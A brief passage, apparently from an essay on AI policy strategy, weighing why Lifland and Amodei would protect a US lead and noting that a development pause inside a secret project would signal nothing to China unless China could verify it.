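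Even this fallback requires a lead, so Lifland and Amodei both have reasons to protect that lead. But Lifland wants the pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and a pause inside a secret project wouldn't show that unless the United States let China verify it.
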